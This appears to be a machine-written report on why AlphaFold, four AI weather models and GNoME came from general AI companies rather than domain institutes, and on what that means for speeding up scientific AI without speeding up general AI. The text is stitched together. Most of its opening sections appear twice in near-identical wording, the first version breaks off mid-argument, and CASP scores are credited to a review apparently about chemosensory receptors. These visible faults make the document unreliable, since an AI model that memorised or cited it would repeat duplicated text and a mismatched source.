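# Why narrow scientific breakthroughs came from general-purpose AI laboratories

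## The six systems, their makers and the question they raise

AlphaFold, FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, GNoME and Aurora are machine-learning systems that came out between 2018 and 2024. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, GNoME looks for stable crystals, and the other four forecast the weather. Each is a narrow scientific system, meaning a model that its makers trained for one scientific task, and none can hold a conversation or write a computer program. Aurora fits the definition slightly less well because it also forecasts air pollution and ocean waves.

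The six systems came from four general AI developers, companies whose main work in AI is general methods, models, chips or cloud services. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaFold, GraphCast and GNoME. NVIDIA built FourCastNet, Huawei built Pangu-Weather and Microsoft built Aurora. Yet domain institutes in structural biology, meteorology and materials science, such as university groups, national laboratories and public agencies, had worked on the same problems for decades. In 2023 Axios' *The race is on to bring AI to weather forecasting* reported that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Huawei claimed to match or beat the world's top-rated forecast model. Britain's Met Office, which runs one of the leading physics-based models, had just announced a partnership to develop AI models.

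Why the companies got there first matters beyond the history of science, because some people want the scientific benefits of AI sooner without also hastening general AI, which they consider dangerous. This approach, here called selective advancement, means speeding up chosen, beneficial uses of AI without speeding up general AI to the same degree. Whether it can work depends a good deal on what the six systems needed from the companies that made them.

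### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape in a laboratory takes months or years. Protein structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence alone. This problem had been open for more than fifty years when DeepMind published its method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). By then, experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins, while billions of protein sequences were known.

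DeepMind first entered AlphaFold in CASP, a contest held every two years, in 2018. Teams predict the structures of proteins from their sequences, and the organisers choose proteins whose structures experimenters have recently solved but not yet made public, so no team can look up the answers. For the 2020 round DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a completely different model, which is what people usually mean by "AlphaFold". It takes a protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. Positions that tend to change together during evolution often lie close together in the folded chain, which gives the network a clue to the shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

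AlphaFold 2's median error in the 2020 contest was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4). The next best method's was 2.8. The error for each prediction is the square root of the mean squared distance between matching carbon atoms over 95% of the chain, after the predicted backbone is laid over the measured one. Kahn (2025) reported in *Five years on, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows why science may be AI's killer app* that more than 240 million proteins had a predicted structure and that 3.3 million people had used AlphaFold 2. However, only about 36% of the predictions for human proteins have a high-confidence score, compared with 73% for the bacterium *E. coli*.

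### Forecasting the weather

In numerical weather prediction, the usual forecasting method, forecasters divide the atmosphere into a grid, estimate its present state from observations, and have a supercomputer solve the equations of motion, heat and moisture forward in small time steps. They use approximate formulas for clouds and other things smaller than a grid box. Lewis Fry Richardson tried the method by hand in 1922, and a six-hour forecast for a single point took him six weeks. Today's standard of comparison comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose physics-based system produces a global ten-day forecast in about an hour.

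An AI weather model learns from past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. Its makers usually train it on ERA5, ECMWF's consistent reconstruction (or "reanalysis") of the atmosphere over several decades. GraphCast, for example, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. Running it forty times, with each prediction fed into the next run, gives a ten-day forecast. The starting state still comes from the weather services' observing networks and conventional systems.

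NVIDIA's FourCastNet was the first of the four, in February 2022. In *FourCastNet*, Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) reported that the model produced a week-long global forecast in under two seconds, on a grid eight times finer than those of earlier AI models. Its forecasts were about as accurate as ECMWF's for up to three days and less accurate after that.

Huawei followed with Pangu-Weather in November 2022. In *Pangu-Weather*, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) reported lower errors than ECMWF's operational forecast on every variable they tested, from one hour to a week ahead. One standard measure is the error in five-day forecasts of geopotential (which tracks large-scale pressure patterns) at an altitude of about 5.5 km. Pangu-Weather's error was 296.7, compared with 333.7 for ECMWF and 462.5 for FourCastNet.

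DeepMind's GraphCast appeared the month after. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, compared it with ECMWF's best single forecast on 1,380 targets (69 combinations of variable and altitude, each at 20 lead times). GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them, and most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere. Training on squared error rewards smooth, blurry forecasts, which could have favoured GraphCast in the comparison, so the team also tested it against ECMWF forecasts blurred to score as well as possible. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88% of the targets.

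Microsoft's Aurora dates from May 2024. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one large model trained on over a million hours of varied atmospheric data and then adapted to separate tasks. Aurora matched or beat the standard physics-based system on 74% of air-pollution targets, and its forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks in four ocean basins in 2022 and 2023 were better than the official agency forecasts.

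It is not quite settled which company's model first beat physics-based forecasts. Bi and colleagues wrote that they had ended the debate with Pangu-Weather, and Bodnar and colleagues later dated the breakthrough to that model. But Lam and colleagues placed it among models whose performance only "begins to approach" ECMWF's, and for a handful of variables. The developers also ran all of these tests themselves. ECMWF now provides a more neutral check by running all four companies' models every day and comparing them with its physics-based forecast and its own AI model, which went into operation in February 2025.

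### Finding stable crystals

Batteries, solar panels and computer chips rely on inorganic crystals, and a crystal is of little use if it tends to decompose into something else. To judge whether a compound is stable, materials scientists compare its energy per atom with that of the lowest-energy mixture of other known substances containing the same elements in the same proportions. The compound's energy per atom minus the mixture's is the decomposition energy. If it is positive, the compound could lower its energy by decomposing into the mixture. If it is zero or negative, no known mixture has lower energy, and the compound is considered stable. On a plot of energy against composition, the stable compounds form the lower boundary, known as the convex hull.

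This stability is calculated from energies, and a material that is unstable by this measure can still last, as diamond does even though graphite has lower energy. The energies usually come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation that is too slow to run on every conceivable crystal.

GNoME is DeepMind's system for choosing which candidate crystals to check with DFT. A neural network estimates the energies of a great many candidates, DFT checks the promising ones, and the results go back into the network's training data for another round. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, November 2023) reported 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the materials already on record. Only 381,000 of them are also stable relative to one another and so lie on the updated hull. Experimenters elsewhere had independently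 made 736 of the predicted structures. Chemists have since disputed how many of the rest are new or useful materials.

### Does the pattern hold?

The six well-known systems came from four companies. The sample is smaller than it looks because three of the six are DeepMind's and four are about weather. The list also includes only famous company systems, so it is not surprising that companies made all of them.

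The four companies also have different aims. DeepMind has pursued general intelligence from the start. Huawei's authors all belong to its cloud division, which rents out computing power. NVIDIA sells the chips on which AI models run, so it has an interest in showing weather agencies what those chips can do. Microsoft sells software and cloud services. The pursuit of general intelligence can therefore explain DeepMind's three systems at most, and cannot explain FourCastNet or Pangu-Weather.

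Nor did the companies always work alone, as the author lists show.

| System | Maker | Paper first public | Authors with no post at the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind | July 2021 | 1 of 34 |
| FourCastNet | NVIDIA | February 2022 | 6 of 13 |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | November 2022 | 0 of 6 |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind, with Google Research | December 2022 | 0 of 18 |
| GNoME | Google DeepMind, with Google Research | November 2023 | 0 of 6 |
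| Aurora | Microsoft | May 2024 | 3 of 18 |

FourCastNet is the clearest exception. Only five of its thirteen authors worked for NVIDIA alone. Two more split their time between NVIDIA and the California Institute of Technology, and the other six came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Rice, Michigan and Purdue. Calling FourCastNet a joint project of a chip company, a national laboratory and several universities would be at least as fair as crediting it to NVIDIA alone.

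Aurora is a milder case. Two of its authors were at Cambridge, one was at National Taiwan University, and five of the Microsoft authors also held university posts. Another Microsoft author, Jonathan Weyn, had led work on some of the earlier AI weather models that Pathak and colleagues cite as predecessors of FourCastNet.

The DeepMind papers are closer to in-house work, though outside scientists contributed to them. AlphaFold 2's one outside author was at Seoul National University. A companion paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021), had co-authors from the European Bioinformatics Institute. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), which presented the successor system, involved Stanford and Princeton. Author lists also leave out informal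 help. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) thanked Kristin Persson and Gerbrand Ceder, two leading materials scientists at Berkeley, for discussions about GNoME.

Many important systems came from outside general-purpose AI laboratories. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared one half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and David Baker of the University of Washington received the other half for designing new proteins by computer. Baker's group also came second in the 2020 CASP contest, with a summed score of 92.1 against AlphaFold 2's 244.0, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. On the day the AlphaFold 2 paper came out, the group published a strong rival, RoseTTAFold, which Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) described in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural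 network*.

In weather forecasting, Ryan Keisler, working alone, published a graph-network model early in 2022. Fudan University's FuXi and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's FengWu followed in 2023. FuXi and FengWu count against the idea that only companies could build such models, but they are weak evidence that weather institutes could have, since both came from centres for AI research. Evo 2, a large model of DNA, came from the Arc Institute, a non-profit biology institute in California, although NVIDIA also took part.

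Broader counts show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that most AI models for science originate in academic and government institutions, whereas industry dominates general-purpose AI. Weather and climate are the exception, with industry in the lead. The report's tables of selected foundation models for 2025 (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) have 24 entries, and at least one of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM and NVIDIA was involved in ten of them, or 42%. These companies were involved in five of the seven entries in Earth science and five of the seventeen in all the other sciences together. The shares are rough because the tables cover only selected models, but the gap between Earth science and the rest is wide.

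The data for biology are more complete. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, and universities made the vast majority of them. Corporations are far more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classes as notable, which looks like a smaller version of the original puzzle.

I would not lean on it too heavily, though.

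## The six systems, their makers and the question they raise

AlphaFold, FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, GNoME and Aurora are machine-learning systems for scientific prediction that came out between 2018 and 2024. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, GNoME looks for stable crystals, and the other four forecast the weather. Each is a narrow scientific system, meaning a model trained for one scientific task, and none of them can hold a conversation or write a computer program. Aurora fits this definition slightly less well because it also forecasts air pollution and ocean waves.

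DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaFold, GraphCast and GNoME. NVIDIA built FourCastNet, Huawei built Pangu-Weather and Microsoft built Aurora. All four are general AI developers, companies whose main work in AI is general methods, models, chips or cloud services. Yet domain institutes in structural biology, meteorology and materials science, such as university groups, national laboratories and public agencies, had worked on the same problems for decades. In 2023 Axios' *The race is on to bring AI to weather forecasting* reported that Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Huawei claimed to match or beat the world's top-rated forecast model. Britain's Met Office, which runs one of the leading physics-based models, had only just announced a partnership to develop AI models.

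Why the companies got there first matters to people who want the scientific benefits of AI sooner without also hastening general AI, which they consider dangerous. This report calls their approach selective advancement, meaning speeding up chosen, beneficial uses of AI without speeding up general AI to the same degree. Whether it can work depends a good deal on what the six systems needed from the companies that made them.

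### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape in a laboratory takes months or years. By 2021, experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins, while billions of sequences were known. Computing the shape from the sequence is called protein structure prediction, and it had been an open problem for more than fifty years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described DeepMind's method for doing it.

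DeepMind first entered AlphaFold in CASP, a contest held every two years, in 2018. The organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have recently solved but not yet made public, so no team can look up the answers. For the 2020 round DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a completely different model and the one people usually mean by "AlphaFold". It takes the sequences of a protein and its relatives as input. Positions that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded chain, which gives the network a clue to the shape. The model predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

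AlphaFold 2's median error in the 2020 contest was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4). The next best method's was 2.8. The error is the square root of the mean squared distance between matching carbon atoms when the predicted backbone is laid over the measured one, calculated over 95% of the chain. Kahn (2025), in *Five years on, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows why science may be AI's killer app*, reported that more than 240 million proteins had a predicted structure and that 3.3 million people had used AlphaFold 2. Only about 36% of the predictions for human proteins carry a high-confidence score, compared with 73% for the bacterium *E. coli*.

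### Forecasting the weather

Forecasters usually use numerical weather prediction. They divide the atmosphere into a grid, estimate its present state from observations, and have a supercomputer solve the equations of motion, heat and moisture forward in small time steps. They use approximate formulas for clouds and other things smaller than a grid box. Lewis Fry Richardson tried the method by hand in 1922, and took six weeks to produce a six-hour forecast for a single point. Today's standard of comparison is the physics-based system run by the intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which produces a global ten-day forecast in about an hour.

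An AI weather model learns from past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. Its makers usually train it on ERA5, ECMWF's consistent reconstruction (or "reanalysis") of the atmosphere over several decades. GraphCast, for example, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It makes a ten-day forecast in forty such steps, each starting from the output of the last. Weather services still supply the initial state.

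NVIDIA's FourCastNet was the first of the four to appear, in February 2022. Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) reported in *FourCastNet* that the model produced a week-long global forecast in under two seconds, at eight times the resolution of earlier AI models. Its forecasts were about as accurate as ECMWF's for up to three days and less accurate after that.

Huawei followed with Pangu-Weather in November. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) reported that it had lower errors than ECMWF's operational forecast on every variable they tested, from one hour to a week ahead. One standard measure is the error in five-day forecasts of a quantity that tracks large-scale pressure patterns about 5.5 km up. Pangu-Weather's error was 296.7, compared with 333.7 for ECMWF and 462.5 for FourCastNet.

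DeepMind's GraphCast appeared a month later. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) compared the model with ECMWF's best single forecast on 1,380 targets (69 combinations of variable and altitude at 20 lead times). GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them, and most of its losses were in the stratosphere. It was trained on squared error, which rewards smooth, blurry forecasts and might have given it an advantage. The team therefore repeated the comparison after blurring each set of forecasts by the amount that most improved its accuracy, and GraphCast still won on 88% of targets.

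Microsoft's Aurora dates from May 2024. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) describe training this single model on over a million hours of varied data and then adapting it to separate tasks. Aurora matched or beat the standard physics-based system on 74% of air-pollution targets, and its forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks in 2022 and 2023 were better than the official ones from agencies around the world.

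The papers disagree about which company first beat physics-based forecasting. Bi and colleagues wrote that they had ended the debate, and Bodnar and colleagues also date the breakthrough to Pangu-Weather. But Lam and colleagues placed Pangu-Weather among models whose performance only "begins to approach" ECMWF's, and only for a handful of variables. The developers ran all of these tests themselves. ECMWF now provides a more neutral check by running all four companies' models every day to compare them with its own AI model, which went into operation in February 2025.

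### Finding stable crystals

Batteries, solar panels and computer chips rely on inorganic crystals, and a crystal is of little use if it tends to decompose into something else. To assess whether a candidate compound is stable, materials scientists compare its energy per atom, *E*, with *M*, the lowest energy per atom of any mixture of other known substances that contains the same elements in the same proportions. The difference *E* − *M* is the decomposition energy. If it is positive, the compound could lower its energy by decomposing into that mixture. If it is zero or negative, no known mixture has a lower energy, and the compound is called stable. On a plot of energy against composition, the stable compounds form a lower boundary called the convex hull.

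This stability is calculated from energies, and a material can last without it. Diamond does, even though graphite has lower energy. The energies usually come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation that is too slow to run on every conceivable crystal.

DeepMind's GNoME uses a neural network to estimate the energies of a great many possible crystals and choose which ones to check with DFT. The DFT results are then added to the network's training data for another round. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, November 2023) reported 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the materials already on record. Only 381,000 of them lie on the updated hull, which also compares the new structures with one another. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. Chemists have since disputed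 how many of the rest are new or useful materials.

### Does the pattern hold?

The six well-known systems came from four companies, but they are a smaller sample than they seem, because three are DeepMind's and four are about weather. The list was also drawn from famous company systems, so it can't show whether breakthroughs are more likely to come from companies.

The four companies also have different aims. DeepMind has aimed at general intelligence from the start. Huawei's authors all belong to its cloud division, which rents out computing. NVIDIA sells the chips that AI models run on, so it has an obvious interest in showing weather agencies what the chips can do. Microsoft sells software and cloud services. The pursuit of general intelligence might help explain DeepMind's three systems, but it explains FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather poorly.

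Nor did the companies always work alone, as the author lists show.

| System | Maker | Paper first public | Authors with no post at the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind | July 2021 | 1 of 34 |
| FourCastNet | NVIDIA | February 2022 | 6 of 13 |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | November 2022 | 0 of 6 |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind, with Google Research | December 2022 | 0 of 18 |
| GNoME | Google DeepMind, with Google Research | November 2023 | 0 of 6 |
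| Aurora | Microsoft | May 2024 | 3 of 18 |

FourCastNet is the clearest exception. Only five of its thirteen authors worked for NVIDIA alone. Two more were at both NVIDIA and the California Institute of Technology, and the other six came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Rice, Michigan and Purdue. It would be at least as fair to call FourCastNet a joint project of a chip company, a national laboratory and several universities.

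Aurora is a milder case. Two of its authors were at Cambridge and one was at National Taiwan University, and five of the Microsoft authors also held university posts. Another Microsoft author, Jonathan Weyn, had led some of the AI weather research that Pathak and colleagues cite as precursors to FourCastNet.

The DeepMind papers are closer to in-house work, though they also involved outside researchers. The AlphaFold 2 paper had one outside author, at Seoul National University. Its companion paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021), had co-authors from the European Bioinformatics Institute. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) had co-authors at Stanford and Princeton. Author lists also leave out informal help. In *Millions of new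 materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) thanked Kristin Persson and Gerbrand Ceder, two leading materials scientists at Berkeley, for discussions about GNoME.

Many important systems came from outside general-purpose AI laboratories. David Baker of the University of Washington received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer; Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the other half. Baker's group also came second in the 2020 CASP contest, with a summed score of 92.1 against 244.0 for AlphaFold 2, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. On the day the AlphaFold 2 paper came out, the group published a strong rival, RoseTTAFold, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021).

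In weather forecasting, Ryan Keisler, working alone, published a graph-network model early in 2022. Fudan University's FuXi and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's FengWu followed in 2023. These two are evidence that organisations other than companies could build such models, but little evidence that weather institutes could, since both came from centres for AI research. Evo 2, a large model of DNA, came from the Arc Institute, a non-profit biology institute in California, although NVIDIA also took part.

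Universities also come out ahead in broader counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that most AI models for science come from academic and government institutions, whereas industry dominates general-purpose AI. Among the sciences, industry leads only in weather and climate. The index's tables of selected scientific foundation models for 2025 (broadly trained models that users can adapt to several tasks) have 24 entries. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM or NVIDIA contributed to ten of them (42%), including five of the seven in Earth science and five of the seventeen in all other sciences. These shares are rough because the tables cover only selected models, but the gap between Earth science and the other sciences is wide.

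Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* comes closer to a census for biology, covering 1,196 models released after September 2024. Universities made the vast majority of them, but corporations are far more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI classes as notable, which looks like a smaller version of the original puzzle.

But part of the contrast comes from how Epoch AI drew up the list. Work can qualify as notable just because a prominent group produced it. The database also includes general language models such as GPT-5.2, which are corporate products almost by definition. Epoch AI's percentages imply about twenty of these, presumably nearly all classed as notable. The count also leaves out any models that drug companies have built but not disclosed.

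Innovation in biology may be shifting from academia toward industry. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic's purchase of the drug-discovery startup Coefficient Bio and OpenAI's partnerships with two biotechnology companies, and suggests that such moves could drive this shift.

The pattern is real, but narrower than the six systems suggest. Companies do not make most scientific AI, but they did produce the first system to predict protein structures at near-experimental accuracy and the first to outperform the best physics-based global weather forecast. Public institutes in both fields had strong reasons to want those results themselves.

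### Three things that narrow science might depend on

To say that these results "needed" AI companies could mean several things.

One reading is that the breakthroughs needed the companies themselves, with their particular teams, budgets and management decisions. On this view, AlphaFold 2's accuracy would have been many years away without DeepMind, even though other groups could read the same papers and buy the same chips. The 2020 contest is good evidence for this view, because AlphaFold 2 was one of 146 entries and the runner-up's error was almost three times as large. But even with that lead, outsiders might have matched the result within a year or two. In that case, DeepMind affected when the breakthrough happened much more than whether it happened.

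Or the results may have needed general machine-learning methods, software and chips, regardless of who used them. All six systems rely heavily on these. AlphaFold 2, FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and Aurora use versions of the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. GraphCast and GNoME are graph neural networks, which pass information between linked points such as atoms or places on the globe. Jumper and colleagues even took one of their training exercises, in which the network fills in hidden parts of the input, from the language model BERT. Most of these methods were openly published, so universities could use them as freely as Google could.

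The six systems don't support the strongest claim, that narrow science needs the largest general models, the successors of GPT and Gemini. None contains a language model, and they are small by comparison. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), Pangu-Weather about 256 million and Aurora 1.3 billion. Epoch AI estimates that even the largest training runs for biology models are about a hundredth the size of those for frontier AI. Newer tools may be different. Google has built a prototype "AI scientist" on Gemini that proposes hypotheses, and Jumper told Kahn that this use of language models excited him, though he doubted they would be much good at designing very novel proteins.

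The prospects for selective advancement differ greatly between these cases. If the companies themselves are essential, a government that wants another AlphaFold must either persuade one of them to build it or set up an organisation that works like them, and a rule that slows the companies down will probably slow the science too. If general methods and chips matter most, publicly funded scientific institutes could achieve a lot, and limits on the largest training runs might do little harm to science. Scientific progress would still not be fully separate from general AI progress, because a better network design or a cheaper chip helps chatbots as well as weather models. If science needs the largest general models, selective advancement mostly fails, since the general capability has to come first. The answer may differ between proteins and weather, and may have changed between 2020 and 2026.

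Data is not on this list because, although technology companies are known for holding a lot of it, they mostly did not hold the data used here. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) described AlphaFold as built on decades of experimental work in structural biology. GNoME started from the openly available Materials Project, and three of the four weather models learned from ECMWF's archive.

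## Public data and benchmarks, and what GNoME added to them

### Data that governments had already paid for

AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a free archive in which experimenters deposit the protein structures they determine. It opened in 1971 with seven structures. By May 2024 it had more than 220,000, according to Anosova's *Thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases*. Many proteins appear more than once, so the number of unique proteins is much lower. Public research agencies and medical charities paid for most of the experiments. A common estimate puts the cost of determining one structure at about $100,000, so replacing the archive would cost about $22 billion.

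AlphaFold 2 also needs the sequences of related proteins, which came from public collections such as UniProt and the Big Fantastic Database. The Big Fantastic Database covers about 2.2 billion sequences, many from DNA that researchers collected from sources like seawater and soil without knowing which organisms it belonged to. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, the AlphaFold 2 paper's only outside author, helped build the database.

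The main dataset for weather forecasting was ERA5. It covers every hour since 1940 on a grid of about 31 km, or some 750,000 snapshots of the global atmosphere. ECMWF makes it by feeding old observations into a modern forecasting system, and the European Union pays for this through its Copernicus climate service. Governments had already paid for the observations, which come from weather stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites. A single generation of weather satellites costs billions of euros.

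GNoME started from the Materials Project, a database founded in 2011 by Berkeley Lab, a US Department of Energy laboratory. It lists known and predicted compounds, along with properties that its staff have calculated, mostly on the department's supercomputers. More than 400,000 people have registered to use it. It held about 155,000 materials when Jakob, Walsh and colleagues downloaded it for *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (2025), a study of its contents. The first entries came from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a collection of crystals that experimenters had made and measured, so the Materials Project too depends on decades of laboratory work.

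### Tests that outsiders could enter

Free data let a company train a model, but the company still had to convince specialists that the model worked. In protein science, it could do so through the CASP contest. Any team can register, and the assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them, so a newcomer has the same chance as a famous laboratory. When DeepMind entered as a newcomer in 2018, the contest gave biologists an independent measure of AlphaFold's accuracy.

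Weather forecasting got a common test in 2020, when researchers from several universities and ECMWF released WeatherBench. They reduced ERA5 to coarser grids that a small group could handle and set a fixed task, predicting large-scale pressure patterns and temperature three and five days ahead for 2017 and 2018. They also supplied scores for simple methods and physics-based models. A machine-learning group with no meteorologists could now download the problem and see how far it was from the state of the art. Jonathan Weyn, who later worked on Aurora at Microsoft, co-wrote WeatherBench. The companies later used finer versions of ERA5 but kept similar measures, including the five-day pressure-pattern error that Huawei used to compare Pangu-Weather with FourCastNet.

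WeatherBench is weaker evidence than CASP because its answers are public. A developer can keep adjusting a model until it does well on the test years, perhaps without meaning to. Forecasting future weather is a blind test, though, and ECMWF gives the companies' models that test by running them every day.

Materials science had no test as good for inorganic crystals. Matbench Discovery, a public ranking, tests how well a model's predictions of stability agree with density functional theory (DFT), which is itself an approximation. Researchers can find out whether a predicted compound can exist only by trying to make it, which can take months. So when DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals, no contest organiser could confirm or reject the claim.

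### Why the data did not give institutes the lead

The institutes gave their data away, so holding it gave them little advantage. They had also built the archives for other uses. Climate researchers rely on ERA5 to study how the atmosphere has changed, and chemists consult the Materials Project before deciding what to make. Kristin Persson, who founded the Materials Project, welcomed GNoME, telling Berkeley Lab, "This is what I set out to do with the Materials Project."

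Materials scientists at the Colorado School of Mines, the University of Illinois and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) also had the idea. Two years before GNoME appeared, Pandey, Qu and colleagues trained a graph neural network to estimate the energies of crystals (*Predicting energy and stability of known and hypothetical crystals*, 2021). They used about 16,500 DFT calculations from NREL's own database and added about 11,000 for hypothetical structures, because a network needs examples of both high-energy and stable crystals to tell them apart.

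That makes about 27,500 calculations. Merchant and colleagues refer to hundreds of millions for GNoME, although this figure probably counts the intermediate steps of each calculation. Between 2021 and 2023, the number of stable crystals known from everyone else's work grew from 35,000 to 48,000, by DeepMind's own recalculation, while GNoME added 381,000. Public data allowed a company with no materials database to enter the field. The gap in results opened up because DeepMind used that data to produce a far larger set of its own.

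### How GNoME works

The quantity GNoME has to predict is the decomposition energy, *E* − *M*, or how far a compound lies above or below the convex hull formed by the other known substances. Suppose that elements A and B form one known compound, AB. Set the energies of the pure elements to zero, and let AB have an energy of −400 meV per atom (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). Now someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. The same atoms could instead form a mixture of AB and leftover A, with half of the atoms in each, so

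*M* = ½ × (−400) + ½ × 0 = −200.

If DFT gives A₃B an energy of −230, then *E* − *M* = −30, so the compound is 30 meV per atom below the old hull and becomes part of the new one. If DFT gives −180, the compound is 20 meV per atom above the hull and counts as unstable.

A later discovery can show that a compound thought to be stable is not. Suppose another compound, A₂B, is found with an energy of −320. A mixture with three quarters of its atoms in A₂B and one quarter in pure A has the same proportions as A₃B, and its energy is ¾ × (−320) = −240. That is lower than −230, so A₃B is now 10 meV above the hull. Comparisons like this reduced GNoME's 2.2 million structures to 381,000. GNoME's crystals also left at least 5,000 supposedly stable materials in older databases above the hull.

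Merchant and colleagues first trained a graph network on about 69,000 materials from a 2018 copy of the Materials Project. The network links atoms less than 4 ångströms apart, passes information along these links several times, and then estimates the energy of the whole crystal. Trained only on this public data, it had an average error of 21 meV per atom, compared with 28 in earlier work. This error is too large to settle a case like A₃B, but small enough for the network to be useful in choosing which candidates to check with DFT.

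The team produced candidates by two routes. One starts from known crystals and swaps some elements for others. Chemists had long made such swaps on a computer, usually replacing every atom of an element at once. GNoME also makes partial swaps, for example replacing only one of two equivalent atoms of an element. This route generated more than a billion candidates, and partial swaps contributed to about 232,000 of the 381,000 final structures.

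The other route starts from a chemical formula without a structure. A separate network estimates whether any crystal with that formula could be stable. If the formula looks promising, a program generates 100 random arrangements of the atoms, and DFT calculations adjust each one towards a low-energy state.

On the swapping route, the team took the median of ten networks' energy estimates for each candidate and kept candidates that seemed to lie within 50 meV per atom of the hull. The limit was generous because a crystal's energy falls when its atoms adjust to a swap. Only the best structure for each formula went on to DFT.

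The team retrained the networks on the DFT results and added the stable crystals to the stock from which the program made new swaps. It repeated this loop six times. On the swapping route, the share of DFT-checked structures that were stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. On the formula route, the success rate rose from under 3% to 33%. The network's average error fell to 11 meV per atom. The team could make more training data whenever it had the computing power to run DFT, whereas language models eventually run short of text to learn from.

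Some of the checks on the final list were encouraging. With a more accurate version of DFT, 84% of the new two- and three-element crystals stayed stable, close to the 90% for the Materials Project. Of the 3,182 compositions the Materials Project had added since the team copied its data in 2021, 2,202 were also in GNoME's database, and the structures matched in 91% of those cases. But apart from a comparison with crystals that experimenters had made in the meantime, these checks only compared one calculation with another.

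### What the chemists found

*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) was the first detailed review of the list by experimental chemists. Cheetham and Seshadri read the first 250 of the 2,047 entries on a public website for GNoME's results, then drew ten compounds at random from the full list of 384,870. All ten had a recognisable counterpart among crystals already on record. They wrote that they had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds", though they expected there to be some.

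Ten is a small sample, but the result is still informative. If only three quarters of the list had known counterparts, ten out of ten would come up about 6% of the time. The implication for novelty is more debatable, because a familiar structure with new elements in it can still be a new and useful compound. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "materials", which they would keep for compounds that do something useful. GNoME had found no materials by that definition, but most entries in any chemical database wouldn't qualify either.

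Other complaints are harder to attribute to definitions. The list contains 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute amounts. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 compounds contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups make up about 11% of the list. Their inclusion is embarrassing in a catalogue of candidates for batteries and solar panels, but a simple filter can remove them.

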